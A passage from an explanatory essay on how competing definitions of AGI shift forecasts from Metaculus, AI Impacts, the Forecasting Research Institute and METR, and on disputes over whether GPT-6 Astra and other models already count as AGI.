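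### One function, many mechanisms

The most general objection to mechanism definitions is multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Putnam used it to argue that pain can't be identical to a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus with a very different brain could presumably feel pain too. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the idea with sorting. Many procedures can put a list in order, and a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out any of them. If general intelligence can also be produced in different ways, it seems arbitrary to accept only the human way.

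In practice, limits on time and memory rule out many mechanisms. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps any that are in the wrong order, can take about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million names. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million. A limit of a billion comparisons would therefore rule out bubble sort but still allow merge sort and several other fast procedures. Similarly, any machine that can learn widely with reasonable amounts of time and memory may need some features of the human mind. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, which suggests that some problems have few good solutions. How far this applies to general intelligence is an open question.

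The objection rules out defining AGI as whole brain emulation, because that definition would exclude Block's Martians and every machine not copied from a brain. Someone can still hold that an accurate emulation would be sufficient for AGI, but not necessary.

A silicon system could meet a definition based on the Common Model, because the model specifies how the parts of a mind are organised and not what they are made of. A Martian with a different set of memory systems, or one that chose several actions at once, would still fail to meet it. To justify excluding the Martian, a supporter would have to show that general intelligence is impossible, or at least impractical, without the human arrangement.

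A list of components works best when it describes what each component does and leaves engineers free to decide how. Any system that works on long projects probably needs some way to update its knowledge, so requiring revisable knowledge is easy to defend. Requiring a workspace of limited size is harder to defend, and engineers could test that requirement by building two otherwise similar systems, one with the limit and one without. But a component described only by what it does is very close to an ability. If "revisable knowledge" means only that a system can learn a client's new address and use it when booking a train, a tester could check that by observing the system's behavior, as an ability-map definition requires.

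## How the definition changes the forecast

Each definition of AGI describes a different event, so people who forecast "AGI" may be predicting different things, and some don't say which. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his State of AI Report of October 2026 with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions a year later, and rated two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that this prediction comes with no definition of AGI, so nobody can tell in advance what would make it wrong.

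### Two sets of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events, has two well-known questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that are "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The harder question has tests that are "all completable by at least some humans", according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies that question's criteria for a prediction market.

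| "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test" with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Get 90% of interview-level programming problems right with its first answer |
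| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

In both cases, one "unified" system has to pass all four tests. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the objects it sees while playing or building.

The forecasters' median dates have moved a good deal:

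| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the latest Metaculus forecasts, the harder tests add three years and two months. In June, the median for those tests was February 2033, and it moved forward by two years and three months in about four months. GPT-6 Astra came out in between, though the medians can't show what changed people's minds. New evidence about AI therefore shifted the date by nearly as much as switching definitions does.

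The October forecast also gave a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI would be before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date was possible because the question resolves to the day when a qualifying system's abilities first became public, even if the judges only agree later that it qualified. So forecasters were giving a 25% chance that an existing system would turn out to be weakly general.

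The model car test probably accounts for much of the four-year gap between the two forecasts, because language models were already good at exam questions and programming problems. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029. Two months later, the median for the first general AI system, which has to pass a similar Turing test as well as the exam, programming and model car tests, was June 2033. The comparison is rough because only 174 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 for the other.

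Robots might learn to build the car sooner than that. According to Epoch AI, most tasks in which robots handle or assemble objects remain largely in the laboratory. But Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges that their designer expected to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, with a robot that washed windows and spread peanut butter. Either way, if AGI is defined by office work, its arrival doesn't depend on when robots can build the car.

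The tests also leave out most of what people mean by "general". The forum comment *None of these indicators actually imply…* describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes one language model on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle all three and could talk about what it was doing, but it might have become worse at everything else.

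The criteria for the harder question also changed. The older version required an average of 90% across exam subjects and at least 75% in each one. By March 2026, according to the copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the 75% minimum had been dropped, so a system that scored 40% in law could make up for it with higher scores in subjects such as physics.

Two sites that use identical criteria can still publish different dates because they summarise beliefs differently. Manifold gives an expected date of 2036, which is an average of all possible dates weighted by probability, while Metaculus gives a median. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2060. The median is 2030, but the expected date is 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060 = 2042.

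### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks some questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others about the full automation of labour, which means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the researchers thought each had a 50% chance of being possible:

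| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* only came out in September 2026.

The forecast for occupations is later than the one for tasks, which is inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. A researcher who expects machines to do every task by 2042 should expect them to do every occupation by then too.

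The survey asked when every occupation would become automatable, not when machines would take over every job. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. This wording counts against an explanation for the later date suggested in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and deployment takes time.

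Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. One possibility is that "every task" makes respondents think of a long list of exercises, while "every occupation" makes them think of a nurse, a plumber and a judge, and of everything that might go wrong in their work.

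How a survey asks for a date also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year when the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. The second method tends to produce later dates, although a consistent forecaster's answers to both would imply the same dates.

These surveys are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 answers. It took the names from conferences where the leading AI companies now publish less, so researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. These limitations don't explain the 56-year gap between the two dates, because both dates come from the same survey.

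A change of definition can also hide a change in expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' date of 2042 falls in that range, but it is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than anyone. Müller and Bostrom had asked about something far easier, machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Experts now expect the harder achievement at about the time earlier experts expected the easier one.

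### A median that depends on AGI arriving

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

As Lee summarises the definition, a system must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A system that did all office work as well as the average employee would not qualify.

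Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was only 80%. A forecaster who holds both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and so would think it more likely than not that AGI comes after 2050 or never. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 50% / 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens some way after 2050.

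The 80% is a prediction about opinion, namely that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share of panellists can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress, because someone certain of slow progress could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had been rapid.

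### Khoja's forecast from the ability map

Adam Khoja's forecast uses the ability-map definition he helped write. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. GPT-5 had scored 57% two months earlier.

The forecast relies on the argument that only memory storage needs a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps. Khoja and Hiscott go through these gaps one at a time. A start-up called Sesame AI had built better voice models than the large companies, so sound may be weak mainly because those companies have not given it priority. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so much less often, so the problem seems solvable. On MindCube, a test of remembering how a space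 is laid out, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, which is still below the human average. Models also become faster and cheaper every year.

Khoja and Hiscott call memory storage the most uncertain gap, but they doubt that closing it will take a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They note that the heads of several AI companies were discussing the problem, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested updating a model's weights while it works through a long context. These discussions show that companies are trying to solve the problem, but they are weaker evidence of when the companies will succeed.

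No system can score above 95% without earning more than half the marks for memory storage, so Khoja's 50% forecast implies at least a 50% chance of a memory breakthrough by the end of 2028. If he thought engineers had an 80% chance of closing the other gaps by then, and that the two were independent, he would have to put the chance of a memory breakthrough at 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, doubts that even a perfect score would be enough. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he guesses that some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark, so a system could reach 100% without them. He treats Khoja's dates as the earliest that AGI might arrive.

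### A straight line through two scores

One can also extrapolate a date from the AGI Scores without judging any of the gaps. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%, an average gain of 1.03 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 38 points to 95% would take another 37 months, until September 2028, which is close to the middle of Khoja's forecast.

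The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the extrapolation assumes that somebody will have solved the hardest problem, memory storage, by 2028. At this pace the score passes 90% in the spring of 2028, and from then on it can rise only if systems start to store memories. Systems scored 0 on memory storage in both 2023 and 2025, so nothing in those scores supports the assumption.

The date also depends on how one combines the ten abilities. Applying different rules to the same two models gives these results:

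| Scoring rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | When a straight line reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with Reynolds's weights | 30% | 64% | Autumn 2027 |
| Plain average (AGI Score) | 27% | 57% | September 2028 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% | September 2035 |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | Never |

An average can be extrapolated because developers work on many abilities at once, so it can rise fairly steadily even if each ability advances in jumps. The lowest score depends on one ability at a time. If a developer solved memory storage completely, the lowest score would jump from zero to 30%, GPT-5's score for speed, and no trend in the preceding years would show when the jump was coming. Fourati's measure has a milder form of this problem, since it would also jump once the memory storage score rose above zero. Its date of 2035 is therefore probably too late, even if one accepts the measure.

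Two scores are also too few to show what kind of curve they belong to, because the straight line and both of the following curves pass exactly through 27% and 57%. If the score grows by a constant percentage, it more than doubles every 29 months and passes 95% in the spring of 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, slowing as it nears 100%, it reaches 95% around the end of August 2030.

A third score would narrow the forecast but might not settle it. For a model released in October 2026, the constant-percentage curve predicts 82%, while the straight line and the S-shaped curve both predict 71%. A score near 71% would rule out the constant-percentage curve but leave both 2028 and 2030 possible. Testers would then have to wait until the other two curves gave different predictions, or look at each ability separately.

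### What trends in task performance measure

METR's time horizons have many more data points. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. If a model's horizon is four hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

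In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. In March METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% after fixing a modelling error.

Forecasters can extend this trend to a task of any length, such as a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. The horizon would therefore reach a month of work in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in January 2028 if each takes 196 days.

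The starting point is uncertain, though. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit. The measure became unreliable just as it approached the task lengths that matter most for AGI. Newer models may be well beyond that figure, or the trend may have slowed since then, and these tasks can't show which.

Even with a perfect measurement of the horizon, a forecaster would have to make three more choices to date AGI. The first is how long a task an AGI should manage, which Ngo's t-AGI scale leaves open. The second is the success rate to require. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their projects, and a standard of 80% gives shorter horizons and later dates. The third is to treat software as a fair sample of work. Success in the Remote Labor Index didn't fall with the length of a project,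 which suggests that software isn't a fair sample.

Mertens and colleagues extrapolate from a wider range of work. They found that AI models' success rate on text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030.

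Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a lower standard than the one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050. A solicitor who can use a draft contract after correcting it might count it as a success. To meet the institute's definition, the draft would have to be better than what nine in ten solicitors could write. Both forecasts would be right if AI reached the lower standard in 2030 and the higher one in 2050.

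### Dates for copying the mind or adding what it lacks

Forecasters who define AGI by mechanism have less to extrapolate. The clearest case is whole brain emulation, which requires a detailed scan of a brain, enough computing power to run the emulation, and enough neuroscience to know what the scan has to include. The date of the first emulation therefore depends on whichever of these comes last.

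Computing power is the easiest of the three to project. The largest supercomputers already match the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, 10¹⁸ operations per second. If supercomputer speed doubled every two years, it would reach the 10²² needed for a more detailed model in about 2053 and the 10²⁵ needed for the most detailed one in about 2073. The two dates are 20 years apart because neuroscience hasn't established how much detail matters.

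The projected date for a whole human brain map depends heavily on which earlier maps are compared. Between the roundworm in 1986 and the adult fruit fly in 2024, the size of the largest whole-brain map doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a human brain map would arrive in about 2107. Extending the growth from the previous record, the fly larva in 2023, to the adult fly in 2024 would give a human map by 2028, though nobody expects one that soon.

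Metaculus asks about mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer, though not about emulation as a definition of AGI. Forecasters gave uploading a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5% chance of happening by five years after AGI. Fewer than 100 people answered each question. Still, someone who counted only an emulation as AGI would have to expect AGI much later than 2030, the site's median forecast for the first general AI system.

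Other forecasts start from parts of the mind that current systems seem to lack. Yann LeCun thinks that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, and that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. In 2024 he said that building the kind of system he had in mind would take years, if not a decade. His main prediction, however, is about which approach will work. He would be proved wrong if language models reached human level in 2028, but their failure to do so would not show how long his own approach will take.

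Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI systems could not keep learning from what people told them, were poor at using computers and did not handle images and sound well enough. He estimated from his experience in the field how long it would take to work through such problems. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, so he used missing mental functions to forecast a result that he defined by tasks.

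### Forecasters who agree on the definition

People disagree about dates partly because they disagree about definitions. Changing "every task" to "every occupation" added 56 years to AI Impacts' median, although logically it should have added none. Forecasts on the Metaculus questions are three years apart, and Khoja's 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 refer to very different achievements.

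Different definitions may explain only part of the gap between Karpathy's forecast and Khoja's. Karpathy's definition is more demanding because it includes physical work, and Khoja and Hiscott say that theirs may not be what he has in mind. But all three name continual learning as a missing piece. Khoja expects it to take one breakthrough, of a kind the field has made recently, and gives even odds that a system will score above 95% by the end of 2028. Karpathy puts AGI around 2035 and thinks the industry makes too many optimistic predictions. If he adopted Khoja's definition, he might bring his date forward, but they would still disagree about how hard it is to make a model learn from experience.

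In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

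This is weaker evidence of disagreement under a single definition than it seems, because the definition is vague. Someone who thinks AGI exists and someone who expects it in 2030 could agree about everything GPT-6 Astra can do but mean different things by "a wide range". The poll can't separate disagreement about what AI can do from disagreement about what the definition means, and its sample of 103 people is small.

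Better evidence comes from questions with fixed scoring rules. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the highest score that any AI would get on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from later results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A dispute about the meaning of AGI can't explain this error, because the experts knew exactly what they were forecasting.

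The Metaculus question about the first general AI system is less exact, but it also has published criteria. The middle half of its forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. That range reflects both each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters, but little of it can come from different definitions.

Todd would rather replace "AGI" with narrower milestones, as the AI Futures Project does in its forecasts. Its milestones include an automated coder, which could replace all the software engineers at a leading AI company, and a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research. These milestones are easier to forecast separately because a system may become an automated coder long before it can run a shop or comfort a patient.

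Yet they haven't led forecasters to agree. In early 2026 Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI could automate AI research before 2029. The AI Futures Project called its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would require roughly the ability Todd described. The months between the two forecasts may explain some of the difference, but neither forecast uses the word "AGI".

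## How AGI would be recognised under each definition

Scoring a forecast of AGI requires a way to tell whether AGI has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that it had (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They based this claim on what language models can do rather than on a new benchmark. In September the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia made much the same claim about GPT-6 Astra, but gave far less argument for it.

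### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues' reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means doing well in each field.
2. People have general intelligence, although they make mistakes and nobody can do everything. General intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task. It doesn't require a human way of thinking or superhuman ability either.
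3. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do. They don't look inside each other's heads first.
4. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
5. Language models provide this evidence, and often more of it than anyone demands of a person.
6. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

The evidence for step 5 comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first tier, the level of a Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the university's San Diego campus found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real humans as human. The second tier, expert level, requires gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative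 and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't demand the third because hardly any human reaches it.

They answer several objections by comparing models with people. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories too. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

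### Is intelligence one thing?

Some critics reject the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence, as well as the answer. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. In people, these abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also plan a holiday, so it is usually safe to judge a person from a few tasks. Language models have much more uneven abilities, so a yes-or-no verdict leaves out information an employer or a government would want about what a model can and cannot do.

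Daniel Story, replying to the comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, noticed a tension between the first two steps. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which need a body, but they call requiring a body anthropocentric. They could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, but Story counts motor control as a cognitive ability, and Google DeepMind's list of faculties also includes it.

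Step 5 has a more practical weakness. At about the same time, Todd judged leading models worse than almost all humans at tasks such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be in a statement. If the definition requires "almost all" cognitive tasks, Olympiad medals can't make up for these failures. Todd agrees that the models were impressively general. His disagreement with Chen and colleagues is mostly about how many gaps a general intelligence can have, and they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

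### Is the same behaviour equally good evidence?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, objects to treating people and machines alike. A look-up table like Block's could produce the right behaviour without intelligence, so it matters where the behaviour came from. In his comparison, a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be if many people were working hard to make imitation apples.

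Passing an exam can be weaker evidence of broad competence in an AI model than in a person. Suppose half the people who take an exam are broadly competent, and that 90% of these pass, compared with 10% of the others. A person who passes then has a 90% chance of being broadly competent. Now suppose half of a group of AI models are broadly competent and 90% of these pass, but the others have trained on so many past papers that 60% of them pass too. A model that passes then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% chance of being broadly competent.

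This supports giving a machine's results less weight than a person's, but Maudlin goes further and denies that any results could show intelligence by themselves. But past exam papers help much less with new kinds of problem, so Chen and colleagues can keep most of their argument if they rely on unfamiliar tasks.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter of reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable "black boxes", systems that observers can judge only by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do. Engineers built language models and know that the models work by predicting the next word or part of a word. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough without intelligence. To establish AGI, researchers would have to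 show that the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does.

No computer could pass that test, because everything a program does follows from its code and its inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Vannacci's statement that AGI is possible in principle. Explaining what a system does in terms of its parts also doesn't rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists traced every human thought to the firing of neurons, people would still be intelligent.

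The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Saying that a model predicts words describes the task engineers trained it to do, but not how it does it. Researchers at Anthropic had to trace a model's internal workings to find out how it added 36 and 59. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* comment, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

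### Learning and acting without a prompt

In two further replies, critics argue that step 2 leaves out something essential. In the first, the missing element is efficient learning. Elisa Freschi points out at Daily Nous that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up Go, the faster learner would probably be ahead for years. That advantage in learning new tasks matters under a learning-efficiency definition.

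The second is the ability to form goals. Chen and colleagues accept that language models rarely act until a user asks them to, but compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions correctly to count as intelligent. Will Conner replies that a general intelligence may need to set itself new goals in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues assume otherwise in the oracle example without showing it. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires a highly autonomous system, while the AGI Score has no entry for autonomy.

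### What Brockman and Huang claimed

When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He thought people might look back in a few years and say that AGI had arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. He also said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there" (AGI Society). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets his remarks as a claim about history rather than a measurement, much as someone might date the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of today's features.

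Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang said in the same post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would soon come into use, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

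TechSpot noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In an earlier podcast, he had accepted a much lower standard, an AI agent that builds an app briefly worth a billion dollars. A system could meet that standard with one lucky product. According to R&D World, Huang put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero.

Nobody can check Huang's claim, which is a bigger problem than his interest in selling chips, since that interest doesn't make the claim false. The Next Web reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but this is hardly more precise. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the systems had to be smarter than, and at what.

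### AGI Society's comparison and the ten tasks

AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that none is generally accepted. Many of the tests have never been run on Astra. The comparison lists "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra on the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't account for.

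It also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. If one model writes proofs and another runs an office, neither has shown that it can do both. Within days of Astra's release, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

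The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient humans. In the order of their list, the groups appear to be:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
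| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges decides who wins.

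Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Fewer than eight would be weak evidence against it, because hardly any human could do eight, and a system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the last group. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for answering Huang with tasks closer to superintelligence after helping to develop the definition behind the AGI Score. The criticism is fair if Marcus treats the ten tasks as requirements for AGI, but the terms of the bet don't make them requirements.

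The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reports that when Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the bet, but nobody has published a test of Astra on all ten, and the nearest evidence covers only parts of them. Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, which uses small grid games, but the bet covers almost any video game. Astra also helped to formalise one proof, but a later clarification of the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In OpenAI's announcement, a legal software company praised Astra's drafting, but a customer's praise doesn't show how often the model invents cases.

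### Astra under the four definitions

Astra easily meets the loosest task-performance definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. By that definition, Astra is a stronger example of AGI than those models were.

OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard, and the results don't show that Astra meets it. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business processes that involve several applications, and 59.3% on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam. These scores alone don't establish whether an experienced worker would do better, but they don't clearly show that Astra outperforms people at most work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below its predecessor's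 position on the firm's version of GDPval and found that it did worse on customer service. Nobody has measured Astra against skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, as the Levels framework requires.

A newer model came close to meeting a narrower task-based definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick takes AGI to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick judged it "almost" AGI. His example also shows why competence at long projects takes so long to recognise,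 since even if the plan looks good immediately, it takes a year to find out whether it earns the money.

The evidence for Astra is strongest under the learning-efficiency definition. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, at least with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, points out in Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. No published test has compared how fast Astra and people learn a trade or a new job over several months. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher interviewed by Musser, says a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

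Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for Astra, or a profile of its performance on Google DeepMind's ten faculties. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, far lower than the 92% it found for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still high enough that Astra would be unlikely to get full marks for memory retrieval. Whether Astra can store new memories for weeks would depend partly on whether the testers allowed it a notes file. Walsh said he was sure someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't give an example. One reliable example would refute a claim of AGI if the task tested an ability on the list.

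Under a mechanism definition, Astra clearly fails if AGI has to be a copy of a brain. It passes if the definition only excludes machines that repeat stored answers, because it solved private games that it could not have memorised. For definitions between these extremes, outsiders lack the evidence to decide, because benchmark scores don't show whether Astra has anything like a human working memory or a store of skills that changes with practice. Marcus wrote at the launch that Astra appeared to be harder to monitor than earlier systems, which would also make it harder to check for these mechanisms.

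### From AGI to superintelligence

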